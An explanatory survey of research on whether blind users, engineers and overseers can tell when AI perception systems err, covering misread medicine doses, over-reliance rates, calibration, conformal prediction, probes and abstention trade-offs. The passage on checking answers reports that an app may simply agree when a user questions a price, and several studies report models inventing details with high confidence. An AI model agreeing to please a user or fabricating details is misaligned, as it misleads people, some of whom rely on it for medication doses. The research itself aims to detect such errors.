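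In *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025) describe models that invent or misread details and leave out important ones, such as a warning on a medicine. In one example, a model mistakes "6mg" for "8mg". If a blind woman prescribed 24 mg relied on that description, she would take three tablets instead of four and get 18 mg. She can count the tablets by touch, but she cannot check their strength that way unless the packaging has braille.

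### What people notice without sight

In *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors*, Hong and Kacorri (2024) measured how many of an object recognition app's mistakes blind people catch. They sent 12 blind people a phone with the app and 15 grocery items. Each person photographed every item twice, judged whether the app had named it correctly, and rated how certain they were. When the app's confidence was low, it answered "Don't know" and the person tried again.

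The app was right 76% of the time. On average, participants heard about seven wrong names in 30 trials and noticed only about half of them. They also rejected about 4% of the right names. They felt certain or very certain in 90% of the trials where they accepted a right name and 84% of those where they accepted a wrong one. Going by the study's averages, an accepted name was right about 86% of the time when the person felt certain and about 79% of the time when they did not, so feeling certain was only slight evidence that the app was right. Even so, eight of the 12 participants did not find errors hard to identify.

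Practice didn't help participants catch more errors either, though they decided faster in the second round, taking about four seconds instead of nearly seven.

The mistakes they caught often contradicted what they could feel. One man knew the app had confused diced tomatoes with chicken broth because broth is more liquid. Mistakes are hard to detect by touch when the app confuses Coke with Diet Coke, whose cans feel the same, or misreads the dose on a medicine label.

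The experiment also made checking easier than usual, because participants were looking for errors and knew which 15 items to expect. The researchers also asked them about the apps they already used. In nine of the 20 pairings of a person with an app, the person never verified the results. "If it says it's a $5 bill, I believe it," one said. At home, though, people know what they bought, which may help them notice a wrong answer.

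People with low vision can use their remaining sight to check an AI's output directly, which totally blind people cannot do. *NavSight in the Wild* (2026) tested a phone app that highlights objects outdoors for people with low vision. It reports that every participant noticed recognition errors by comparing the highlights with what they could see, though they may have missed others.

### Trust in daily use

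Gonzalez Penuela, Hu and colleagues built an app similar to Be My AI and asked 20 blind and low-vision people to use it for two weeks (*Towards Understanding the Use of MLLM-Enabled Applications for Visual Interpretation*, 2025). In a first analysis of 60 uses by six participants, trust averaged 3.75 out of 5 and satisfaction 4.15. Satisfaction averaged 2.76 in the team's earlier study of apps without multimodal large language models.

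The six people asked 80 questions. The app answered 58 correctly, 15 incorrectly and five partly, and left two unanswered. While one man was setting up a braille printer, the app described nonexistent braille labels on the ink cartridges. He realised something was wrong and challenged the description. A woman asked how much Tylenol, a painkiller, she should take, and a wrong answer could have hurt her.

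The full analysis, *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (2026), covers 551 uses of the app. The app's first descriptions averaged 2.9 out of 3 for accuracy, but 22% of its answers to follow-up questions included invented details. A good first description gives people a reason to trust the next answer, which is more likely to be wrong. The app used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and newer models probably make fewer mistakes, but blind users still can't check for the ones that remain.

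Users' satisfaction with an AI description is a poor measure of its accuracy, because a conversation that ends with an undetected error also feels successful. Participants in Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues' study considered most of their conversations successful. They caught some mistakes from general knowledge, such as when the app gave an implausibly old expiry date for a bag of salad. But a few accepted wrong readings of microwave panels and washing machine knobs, which they had no similar way to check.

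### Checking the answer and blaming the photograph

Users do adjust their trust to the stakes. Sakib, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users*, interviewed six people, one of whom always double-checks medicine but doesn't care whether a can holds Coke or Pepsi. Their methods of checking included:

- taking three or four photographs from different angles and believing an answer that comes up three times;
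- scanning the barcode first, then seeing whether the description matches;
- calling a human volunteer when the answer concerns money or a document and the app is behaving strangely.

Others in Hong and Kacorri's study compared two apps. People who check only when an answer seems odd can miss a wrong dose such as "8 mg", because it sounds plausible, so always checking medicine is safer.

Users also question the app's answers. One of Sakib and colleagues' interviewees liked being able to ask, "Are you sure that's a red shirt?" and hear that it was maroon. But an app may change its answer just because the user questioned it. When Be My AI gave the price of a dog bed as $699.90, a participant in Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues' study asked whether it was $69.99, and the app corrected itself. The researchers could not tell whether it had reread the price or merely agreed with him. For the medicine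 label, it would be safer to start a new conversation and ask for the strength without suggesting a number.

When an answer turns out to be wrong, people often blame their own photograph. "It's garbage in, garbage out," one of Sakib and colleagues' interviewees said, listing poor lighting and the wrong distance as possible causes. They are sometimes right. Nine of Hong and Kacorri's 12 participants found it hard to frame a picture, and when their app answered "Don't know", people often solved the problem by turning the object round.

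Users who blame their aim for an error when the photograph was fine can be harmed, because they learn nothing about the model's reliability and may fully trust the next answer if they believe they held the phone properly. Sakib and colleagues want apps to distinguish between a bad picture and an uncertain model. A user who hears "The label is out of focus" would know to take another photograph, while one who hears "The label is in focus, but the strength is unclear" would know to ask someone.

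### When a second reading helps

A second reading of the label helps only if it does not repeat the first one's mistakes, as with two perception systems in one car. Suppose an app reads 10,000 medicine labels and gets the strength wrong on 200, and a second reading of each label is also wrong 200 times. The table shows what happens if the two readings share few, half or most of their errors, assuming that a shared error always produces the same wrong number.

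| Errors the two readings share | First app's errors exposed | First app's errors repeated | Chance of error when both agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 200 (independent) | 196 | 4 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 100 of 200 | 100 | 100 | 1 in 98 |
| 180 of 200 | 20 | 180 | 1 in 55 |

A single reading has a 1 in 50 chance of being wrong. If two readings share most of their errors, their agreement barely lowers that chance, although the user will probably feel much safer.

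Asking the same app again about the same photograph probably ranks near the bottom of the table, because it can expose a mistake caused by random word choice but not one the model makes every time. A new photograph helps if glare or a fold hid part of the number. A different model helps if the first misread a clear picture, but neither model can read a digit covered by the user's thumb, and both may guess the drug's most common strength instead.

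Switching apps does not guarantee a different model. In 2025 Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues described Be My AI and Seeing AI as using models from the GPT-4 family or equally advanced ones, so some users who compared the two apps may have been comparing closely related models.

A barcode is a better check because it fails for different reasons. On a shop-bought packet, it can identify the product and usually the strength, but it will not contain the instructions a pharmacist printed for one patient. A pharmacist can supply both the product details and the instructions. If the two readings were independent, they would disagree on only about 4% of labels, so the woman would rarely need to call. She would have to call every time they disagreed, because she could not tell which reading was right.

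### Showing where descriptions differ

Chen and colleagues built a tool that automates this comparison. It sends a photograph to three models from different companies, three times each, and another model combines the nine descriptions. The user gets one description that includes the alternatives, such as "the chair is red, pink, or magenta", and a summary of which details the models share, which conflict and which come from only one model.

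Fifteen blind people, some with light perception, tried it on nine difficult pictures, including medication, a map and a chart. They had up to four minutes per picture to point out anything wrong, speculative or a matter of opinion. Each person saw three pictures with one description, three with a list of all nine descriptions, and three with the combined text and summary.

| | One description | List of nine | Combined text and summary |
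|---|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged per picture | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| Wrong or speculative claims correctly flagged, in total | 18 | 69 | 91 |
| Sound claims wrongly flagged, in total | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Average reliability rating, out of 7 | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

People flagged 4.9 times as many claims with the combined version as with a single description, nearly always because the descriptions disagreed. With only one description, they relied on weaker signs, such as missing detail or hesitant wording. One participant thought a chart description was very reliable because it sounded factual, although it contained some of the worst errors in the study.

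The 4.9 figure probably overstates the benefit, because nine descriptions contain more claims than one and so more errors to find. The study also does not report how many errors people missed, so the over-reliance rate is unknown. The drop in perceived reliability was reasonable for pictures chosen to be difficult, but the same drop for an easy picture could make people reject good answers. One participant doubted a correct detail about Romania on the map because only some of the models had mentioned it.

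Suppose two of the models read the medicine label as 8 mg every time and the third reads it as 6 mg every time. The tool can display this as "8 mg (67%) or 6 mg (33%)". The woman now knows there is a problem, which a single description would have hidden. But 67% is the share of readings that gave 8 mg, not the chance that 8 mg is right, and if she goes with the majority she will take the wrong dose. If all nine readings are wrong in the same way, the summary will list 8 mg under "agreements". A warning that all three models leave out will not appear anywhere.

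Fourteen of the 15 participants preferred variations to a single description, and 11 liked the summary best. Thirteen found the full list too much to listen to. Participants wanted the tool mainly for serious matters, such as health or the path of a tornado, and for matters of taste, where several opinions are useful in themselves.

### Scoring the explanation

Another approach is to ask the model to explain its answer and then score the explanation. He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *Believing without Seeing*, propose two scores. Visual fidelity is the share of details in the explanation that a second model confirms when it looks at the picture:

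fidelity = details confirmed / details checked

Contrastiveness measures whether the explanation supports the chosen answer more than the alternatives. Software removes the possible answers from the explanation, so that the wording cannot give the answer away, and estimates how strongly the remaining text supports each option:

contrastiveness = support for the chosen answer / total support for all the options

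In one example, a model identified the time of day in a photograph as noon, but the correct answer was afternoon. Its explanation mentioned a clock, without giving its time, and shadows that supposedly showed the sun at its peak. Fidelity was 0.50. The explanation supported noon at 0.98, but also afternoon at 0.72 and morning at 0.01, so contrastiveness was about 0.57. Multiplying the two scores gives 0.29, which is low even though the explanation sounds convincing.

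To test whether the scores help people, He and colleagues showed participants a question, a model's answer and its explanation, but not the picture. Participants judged the answer correct or incorrect, or said they were unsure. The questions came from A-OKVQA, a dataset of multiple-choice questions that need general knowledge, and VizWiz, a dataset of questions that blind people asked about their own photographs. The team chose 100 questions from each, half of which the model had answered wrongly. Each version of the test had 30 participants per dataset, who made 300 judgements.

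The table gives the results for A-OKVQA. The first two columns of figures are the over-reliance and under-reliance rates.

| What participants saw with the answer | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Correct judgements, excluding "unsure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 60.7% | 14.0% | 59.1% |
| Explanation and a random number | 50.7% | 18.0% | 59.9% |
| Explanation and the two scores multiplied | 45.3% | 8.7% | 70.2% |

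The combined score cut over-reliance by 15.4 percentage points. However, a random number labelled as the AI's confidence cut it by 10 points, apparently by making people more suspicious in general, since they also rejected more right answers. The combined score did better because it made people less likely both to accept wrong answers and to reject right ones. Even with this score, people accepted nearly half of the wrong answers.

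The VizWiz test covered only visual fidelity. Over-reliance fell from 55.3% to 44.7% when participants saw a numerical score, and to 42.0% when they instead read which details the second model had and had not confirmed. Under-reliance barely changed with the score but fell from 20.0% to 13.3% with the written details.

These participants were stand-ins for blind users. They were recruited by He and colleagues through Prolific, a website for paid research, and selected by language, education and record on the site, not by vision, so most were presumably sighted. They had not taken the photographs, could not touch the objects and read the explanations on a screen. A blind person in their own kitchen has more clues, but also has to listen to everything and face the consequences of a mistake. Chen and colleagues cite research in which blind people found such models' answers more plausible than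 sighted evaluators did. The experiment shows that the scores can help someone who lacks the picture, but the size of the effect for blind users is unknown.

The medicine label example shows that an explanation can have fairly high fidelity even when the only detail that matters is wrong. Suppose the explanation is "The bottle has a white label with the drug's name and 8 mg printed below it." A second model confirms the bottle, the white label and the name, but not the 8 mg, so fidelity is 3 out of 4, or 0.75. Contrastiveness helps little, because computing it involves removing the possible answers from the explanation, which deletes the number. If the options are 4, 6 and 8 mg, the remaining text supports all three about equally, and the score is about 0.33.

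The scores multiply to 0.25. A correct reading with every detail confirmed would get 0.33, so the woman would have trouble telling the two readings apart. If the second model also misread the number, the wrong reading would get 0.33 too. Telling her plainly that the second model could not confirm "8 mg" would be much more useful than giving her either score.

Contrastiveness also requires a list of alternative answers, which real questions about photographs rarely come with. For VizWiz, the researchers gave a model the right answer and had it write plausible wrong ones. An app used at home does not have the right answer, so it would need another way to produce alternatives.

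### Risk and independence

Without an imperfect app, blind people often have to wait for someone, ask a stranger or do without. Many of Hong and Kacorri's participants preferred to check their photographs without sighted help, and the researchers suggest privacy may be one reason. For example, a medicine label can reveal to a volunteer an illness that someone would rather keep private.

People also value being able to find things out for themselves. One participant in Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues' study imagined doing her own grocery shopping with the app's advice. Another photographed the view from an aircraft window and was delighted to learn that a second plane was parked beside hers. She would have lost very little if the app had been wrong about this.

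Users also describe the risks concretely. One of Hong and Kacorri's participants worried about misread expiry dates, saying "I could get sick". A participant in Chen and colleagues' study said that some blind people who don't know AI well give it a "God" image. A participant in Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues' study never fully trusted the app because, in her experience, human descriptions were nearly always more accurate.

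For the plane or a can of soda, a quick answer that is usually right is useful even if nobody checks it. For the tablets, the woman can still use the app to find the right bottle, then ask a pharmacist to confirm the strength. She gives up some independence for that one fact. She would lose much more if she had to verify everything, and she would probably stop doing it.

Better tools could let blind people check more descriptions themselves. Many existing methods of explaining a model's output use coloured heat maps, which blind people cannot see. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) cites research by disabled scholars who found that the ways of verifying an output are often inaccessible too. It also describes ImageExplorer, a system that let blind people explore a picture by touch in several layers and made them more sceptical of AI errors than captions did.

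Liu, Dua and colleagues (2026), in *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can*, apply a similar idea to places. Their system puts a map on a laptop's trackpad, which vibrates when the user's finger crosses into a building. A spoken assistant answers questions about the map. In a test before the user study, it gave the expected answer to 83% of 393 questions. If the assistant says a theatre is to the north-east, the user can move a finger that way and feel whether the theatre is there. The user can therefore check the assistant against the map, but not whether the map is up to date.

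## Whether a perception system can tell when it is wrong

Someone who cannot see medicine labels and uses an app to read them would be much safer if the app flagged the labels it was likely to misread. Most perception systems already produce a confidence score that could be used for this. A detector might report "pedestrian, 84%", and engineers can make a car slow down, or an app ask for another photograph, whenever the score is low. This helps only if the score tends to be low when the system is wrong.

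### Where the confidence number comes from

The last layer of a classification network computes a score for each possible label, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into percentages:

confidence in label k = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j)

Here z_k is the score for label k, and the sum covers all the labels. If the scores for pedestrian, cyclist and lamp post are 4, 2 and 1, the exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, and the confidences are 84%, 11% and 4%. The system reports the label with the highest confidence.

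This calculation doesn't measure how often the network is right. The percentages always add up to 100%, so a network with only these three labels will divide the full 100% among them even when the picture shows a kangaroo. Training also tends to inflate the network's confidence. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) explain that once a network labels almost all its training images correctly, further training can still lower its loss by raising its confidence. In one of their tests, this late stage of training cut the error rate on new images from 29% to 27% but made the confidence percentages less accurate.

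A detector assigns a confidence score to each box it draws around a possible object. If it draws no box around a pedestrian, there is no score, so a confidence threshold cannot catch the error.

### Calibration and discrimination

A model's confidence figures can be useful in two ways. Confidence calibration means the figures match how often the model is right, so that 90 of every 100 answers given with 90% confidence are correct. Discrimination means wrong answers get lower confidence than right ones.

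The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error. Testers group answers by confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in group b and n is the total. Here is an invented model that gives 1,000 answers:

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
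|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 540 | 90% | 5 points | 3 points |
| 80% | 300 | 210 | 70% | 10 points | 3 points |
| 60% | 100 | 50 | 50% | 10 points | 1 point |

This model's expected calibration error is 7 percentage points. Suppose another model gives the same 1,000 answers, 800 of them correct, but assigns 80% confidence to every one. Its calibration error is zero, but its confidence is useless for finding the 200 errors because it is the same for correct and incorrect answers.

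The AUC, a common measure of discrimination, is the chance that a randomly chosen error has lower confidence than a randomly chosen correct answer, with ties counting as half. A score of 50% is no better than guessing. The badly calibrated model in the table scores 71%, and the perfectly calibrated one scores 50%. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) describes two simulated models that have different calibration errors but the same AUC, because one model's confidences are a shifted copy of the other's.

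A robot that has to decide when to stop needs mainly discrimination, because its designers can choose the threshold. Calibration matters more when someone has to weigh the confidence score against other evidence, such as a search team deciding whether to leave a valley.

### Rescaling confidence and comparing models

The simplest way to correct overconfidence is temperature scaling. Engineers divide all the scores by a single number, the temperature, before applying softmax. They choose the temperature that best fits a set of images held back from training. With a temperature of 2, the scores 4, 2 and 1 become 2, 1 and 0.5, and the confidence in "pedestrian" falls from 84% to 63%. When Guo and colleagues used this method on a 110-layer network that sorted pictures into 100 classes, the network's calibration error fell from 16.5% to 1.3%.

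Temperature scaling never changes which label ranks first, so it corrects no errors. It also does little to separate right answers from wrong ones. With two labels, it leaves the ranking of answers by confidence unchanged, so an engineer only has to move the threshold to accept the same answers as before. Some other calibration methods do harm. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, found that popular ones often make right and wrong answers harder to separate. The temperature setting also suits only the conditions in which engineers chose it. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites a large comparison in which both accuracy and calibration got worse when the images changed.

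Another approach is to train several networks from different random starting points and treat their disagreement as a warning. A version that needs less training runs one network several times with random parts switched off. Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*, note that the extra training or computing limits the use of both in real-time detection. The networks also learn from the same images, so they can make the same mistake. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, add that disagreement shrinks as the training set grows, even though objects missing from it remain just as unfamiliar.

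The benefits of these more elaborate methods are inconsistent. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) compared confidence scores by having a system withhold its least confident answers and measuring the error rate among the rest, averaged as the system withheld more answers. On wildlife photographs, switching off random parts of a network cut this average from 6.2% to 5.3% for an older type of network but raised it from 8.6% to 11.3% for a newer one. No published method in the comparison beat plain softmax confidence across a realistic range of failures.

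### Recognising unfamiliar images

A system could instead look for inputs unlike its training data. Some detectors measure how far an image's features (the numbers a network computes on the way to its answer) are from those of the training images. Others treat low confidence as a sign that the image is unfamiliar.

Li and colleagues argue that neither confidence nor feature distance measures whether an image is unfamiliar, because training only teaches a network to tell its known labels apart. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its features for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats, and a distance-based detector scored an AUC of 54%, where chance is 50%. They also tested confidence-based detectors on 14 networks. When set to accept 95% of familiar images, the detectors accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

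Adding an "anything else" label helps only if developers can guess what else the system will encounter. In another test, a network learned to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as its examples of "anything else". It then labeled bottles and cans as "anything else", but not hamsters and mice.

A system can also be right about an unfamiliar image. SMIRK's anomaly filter rejected a road worker in thousands of images where the pedestrian detector had found him. The 2022 comparison of confidence scores supports this. Detectors of unfamiliar input did best on images completely unlike the training set, but plain confidence scores did better on subtler changes, such as blur or a new variety of a known object. If engineers know a likely cause of failure, they can have the system check for it directly, as Tesla's visibility alerts are meant to do for glare and fog.

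### Reading a network's internal features

A network's confidence score leaves out most of what the network computes about an image. One common image classifier represents each picture with 768 numbers. According to *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026), small changes along 767 of the 768 independent directions in which those numbers can vary have essentially no effect on the top confidence score. A separate monitor, often called a probe, can use all 768 numbers to predict whether the classifier's answer is wrong.

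Srinivasan and Nordström (2026), in *Does VGGT Know What It Does Not Know?*, tested this on VGGT, a network that estimates a scene's three-dimensional shape and the camera positions from photographs. A robot could use such a network to track its own position. VGGT gives a confidence for each point in the scene but none for the camera positions, so users have to judge how reliable those positions are from the confidence in the points.

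The test used 903 deliberately difficult pairs of photographs, such as a gate seen from the air and from the ground. People had marked matching points in each pair. The camera positions that VGGT estimated determine a line in one photograph on which each point from the other should lie. A pair counted as a failure if the marked points typically missed their lines by more than 50 pixels, about 5% of the image's width. VGGT failed on 34.9% of pairs.

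The probe was a simple statistical model that estimated the probability of failure from VGGT's internal features. The researchers left VGGT unchanged and tested the probe only on categories of photographs that were not in the probe's training data.

| | VGGT's own confidence | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, all pairs | 79.7% | 93.5% |
| AUC, more confident half of pairs | 69.9% | 90.0% |
| Failures caught when flagging about 350 pairs | 68% | 88% |
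| Failure rate after discarding the worst-ranked half | 12.4% | 3.8% |

VGGT still failed on 12.2% of the pairs in the half where its confidence was higher. Its confidence on the gate was higher than on 74% of pairs, although its typical miss there was 141 pixels. The probe estimated an 83% chance of failure on the gate.

A classifier trained on everything VGGT outputs reached an AUC of only 77.7%, so the probe was using more than the information in those outputs. The useful information appears only partway through the network. Probes of the layers that process each photograph separately never exceeded 65%, but AUC rose from 69% to 93% over a few of the layers that combine the two photographs. This makes sense because neither photograph alone shows that the pair is hard to match. A second network, π³, gave a similar result. It failed on 27% of the pairs in the half where it was more confident.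 Within that half, its own confidence predicted failure at close to chance, while a probe scored 92.7%.

The main weakness of a probe is that it learns the kinds of failure in its training examples and may miss others. Srinivasan and Nordström applied theirs without retraining to photographs of landmarks, where it identified large errors in the camera's direction with an AUC of 97.5%, though there were only 22 such errors. Indoors, VGGT mostly failed in a different way, getting the direction of movement wrong when the camera had barely moved. The same probe scored 44% on the indoor failures, which is worse than chance. A new probe trained on indoor examples scored 91%, so the information needed to detect these failures was available, but training the probe required labelled examples, which developers cannot collect for a kind of failure they have never seen.

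### Vision-language models that watch a robot

A general-purpose model that accepts images and text could avoid the need for labelled failures, since engineers can ask it whether a situation looks dangerous. Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* with three small open models: Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL and LLaVA-OneVision. They used 25 recordings, totalling 34,912 frames, from robots moving around people and obstacles. Contact and distance readings determined whether each frame was "safe", "potentially unsafe" or "unsafe". The threshold for "unsafe" was between 35 and 60 centimetres from a person or obstacle, depending on the robot.

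Each model received between two and 32 recent frames, with or without data on the robot's movement and its distance from obstacles. Qwen was the most accurate, at up to 73.4%, but 71.6% of the frames were safe, so always answering "safe" would have been almost as accurate. No model in any configuration recognised more than 1.06% of the unsafe frames, or about 15 out of 1,419.

The researchers then measured the correlation between confidence and correctness. A value of 1 is a perfect match, 0 means no relationship, and a negative value means the system tends to be more confident when it is wrong.

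| Model | Camera frames only | With movement and distance data |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.29 to 0.35 | 0.19 to 0.34 |
| LLaVA | 0.06 to 0.29 | 0.09 to 0.25 |
| InternVL | −0.52 to −0.02 | −0.18 to 0.13 |

Qwen's confidence was consistently but only moderately informative. InternVL's was often misleading. With camera frames alone, it tended to be higher when the model was wrong, so a robot that stopped at low confidence would have stopped at the wrong times. Even Qwen's results are weak evidence about the most dangerous errors, because unsafe frames were only 4% of the total and the correlation mostly reflects confidence on the other 96%.

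Farooq and colleagues also checked whether the models gave a warning before each of 86 unsafe events, counting any answer of "potentially unsafe" as a warning. A warning was useful if it left the robot enough time to react and brake, plus a safety margin, and came no more than five seconds earlier than necessary. The best configuration, InternVL with two frames, gave 19 useful warnings. Another 49 came too early and 11 too late, and it missed seven events. An early warning can still prevent a collision if the robot slows down, but these counts leave out false alarms.

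The models had 7 to 8 billion parameters and were not trained for the task. Stronger current models may be more accurate, but that would not necessarily make their confidence more reliable. Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, gave vision-language models pictures with added text saying that a visible object was not there. Models misled by the text often remained confident. Choosing the most confident model for these pictures gave an error rate more than 40 percentage points higher than the most accurate model's.

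### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) traces to Vladimir Vovk and collaborators in the 1990s, replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers. It comes with a mathematical guarantee about how often the set contains the right one. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most widely used version:

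1. Set aside n labelled images that the network did not see in training.
2. For each image, compute an error score, which is 1 minus the network's confidence in the correct label.
3. Choose a tolerated error rate α. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
4. For a new image, report every label with a confidence of at least 1 − q.

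With 99 images and α set at 10%, q is the 90th score. If q is 0.85, the set includes every label with at least 15% confidence. The image from earlier, with 84% for pedestrian, 11% for cyclist and 4% for lamp post, gives the set {pedestrian}. An image with 60% for cyclist, 35% for pedestrian and 5% for lamp post gives {cyclist, pedestrian}, and the car should plan for either.

The guarantee is

P(correct label is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

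The guarantee holds however poor the network is. If the new image comes from the same source as the 99 others, its error score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the correct label. However, a poor network needs large sets to meet the guarantee, and a set that lists every label gives the car no useful information, even though it always includes the correct one.

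The 90% is also an average. If one image in ten has glare, the sets could contain the correct label 95% of the time without glare and only 45% of the time with it, and still meet the guarantee. The 90% is averaged over the choice of calibration images too, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out. With only 99 calibration images, the sets produced by one particular threshold will usually contain the correct label between 83% and 95% of the time.

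The argument about rankings depends on exchangeability, meaning the new image could have appeared anywhere among the calibration images without changing the probabilities. If engineers collect those images on clear days and the car drives at night, the new error scores will tend to be higher, and the guarantee no longer applies. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) presents a correction that recovers some of the lost reliability but makes the sets larger.

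In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) tested a detector of vehicles, pedestrians and other objects, using a related method that limits the share of objects missed, in this case to 20%. With a threshold chosen on clear days, the detector missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. Separate thresholds for night-time images brought misses back within the limit but produced between 43 and 117 false alarms per image, too many for any car to brake for. Using separate thresholds also requires the car to identify the conditions it is in, and the study's camera-based weather estimators could not reliably detect fog.

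### The price of abstaining

A system that abstains when its confidence is low will miss fewer errors but will also stop when nothing is wrong. Suppose a hospital delivery robot judges 10,000 times that the way ahead is clear, and is wrong 100 times. The table shows what might happen at different thresholds. The last three columns add the missed errors to the needless stops, counting each missed error as 10, 100 or 1,000 needless stops.

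| Robot stops if confidence is below | Errors missed | Needless stops | Cost at 10 | Cost at 100 | Cost at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never stops | 100 | 0 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 60% | 50 | 100 | **600** | 5,100 | 50,100 |
| 80% | 20 | 600 | 800 | **2,600** | 20,600 |
| 95% | 5 | 3,000 | 3,050 | 3,500 | **8,000** |

Catching each further error requires more needless stops. Moving from no threshold to 60% adds two needless stops per error caught, while moving from 80% to 95% adds 160. The strictest threshold is therefore worthwhile only if a missed error is at least 160 times as bad as a needless stop. That might be true if the robot could knock over a patient, but not if it would only bump a laundry cart.

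Better discrimination makes the trade-off less severe. If the robot's confidence were unrelated to its errors, it would have to stop for 80% of its judgements to catch 80 of the 100 errors, making 7,920 needless stops instead of 600.

Taylor and colleagues propose making the choice explicit. Engineers state how many false alarms, λ, they would accept to avoid one missed object. If a detected box has probability p of containing a real object, ignoring it has an expected cost of λp, and responding to it has an expected cost of 1 − p. The car should respond when

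p ≥ 1 / (1 + λ)

If one miss is as bad as 99 false alarms, the car should respond to anything with at least a 1% chance of being real. This rule needs good calibration as well as discrimination, because a detection marked 1% might have only a 0.1% chance of being real. The work so far describes the method but does not test it in full.

Abstaining also requires a safe alternative. A delivery robot in a corridor has one, but a car in a motorway lane may not. The alternative is often to hand the decision to a person, which helps only if that person responds sensibly to the warning.

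## Whether people can tell when a perception system is wrong

Suppose a hospital delivery robot stops in a corridor and prompts a nurse to check whether the way is clear. The nurse has to decide whether the prompt deserves attention, and gets no prompt when the robot makes an error with high confidence. Many experiments have tested how well people make such judgements, but the results depend heavily on what the researchers measure.

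### Measuring judgement

The simplest method is to ask people how much they trust the system. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) reviewed 96 papers that tried to match people's trust to a system's abilities. Most often, researchers checked whether people reported more trust in a reliable system than in an unreliable one, but people can do so and still trust both too much.

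Trust ratings also rise for reasons unrelated to reliability. Heron and Lau's *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) reports a small pilot study in which people solved puzzles with a talking robot. Participants gave higher trust ratings to a version that offered encouragement and unprompted help, but they were not reliably more accurate with it.

Researchers can instead observe what people do and calculate rates of over-reliance and under-reliance. Raees and Papangelis describe two further measures for studies in which participants make an initial decision before they see the advice. Relative AI reliance is how often people who start with a wrong answer switch to correct advice. Relative self-reliance is how often people who start with a right answer keep it when the advice is wrong. However, researchers can't infer motives from behaviour alone, since someone may accept an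 output just to save effort.

In a prediction test, people say what they expect the system to do next. *Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality* (2025) measures how often people correctly guess whether an object is inside a robot's field of view. Researchers could similarly show drivers recordings of cyclists in low sun and ask whether the car will detect them. This would test drivers' knowledge of the system without endangering anyone, but it would not test whether they would brake in time.

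Signal detection theory separates a person's ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones from their general willingness to accept outputs. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using it to study human oversight. Let H be the share of right outputs that a person accepts and F the share of wrong outputs that they accept. Then

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

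bias: c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 95% becomes 1.64. A person with a sensitivity of zero accepts wrong outputs as readily as right ones. A person with a negative bias tends to accept outputs, and one with a positive bias tends to reject them.

### Equal trust, unequal judgement

Suppose two groups of inspectors use software that labels welds as cracked or sound. Each inspector judges 100 welds, and the software labels 80 of them correctly. The table shows the average results for an inspector in each group.

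| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Trust rating, out of 7 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Outputs accepted | 80 | 80 |
| Right outputs accepted | 64 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 16 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Under-reliance rate | 20% | 5% |
| Over-reliance rate | 80% | 20% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0 | 2.5 |
| Bias (c) | −0.84 | −0.40 |
| Correct final decisions | 68 | 92 |

Group A accepts four outputs in five whether they are right or wrong, and would make 12 more correct decisions by accepting everything. Both groups' trust still looks well calibrated, because they report the same trust and accept outputs exactly as often as the software is right.

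Now suppose a warning makes group A accept only half of the outputs. Its over-reliance rate falls from 80% to 50%, but its sensitivity is still zero and its correct decisions drop from 68 to 50.

The same calculation, applied to the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, gives a sensitivity of about 0.3 for people who saw only the model's verdict and 0.4 for those who also saw separate verdicts with explanations. Bias changed more, from −0.31 to −0.55, so the extra information mainly made people more willing to agree.

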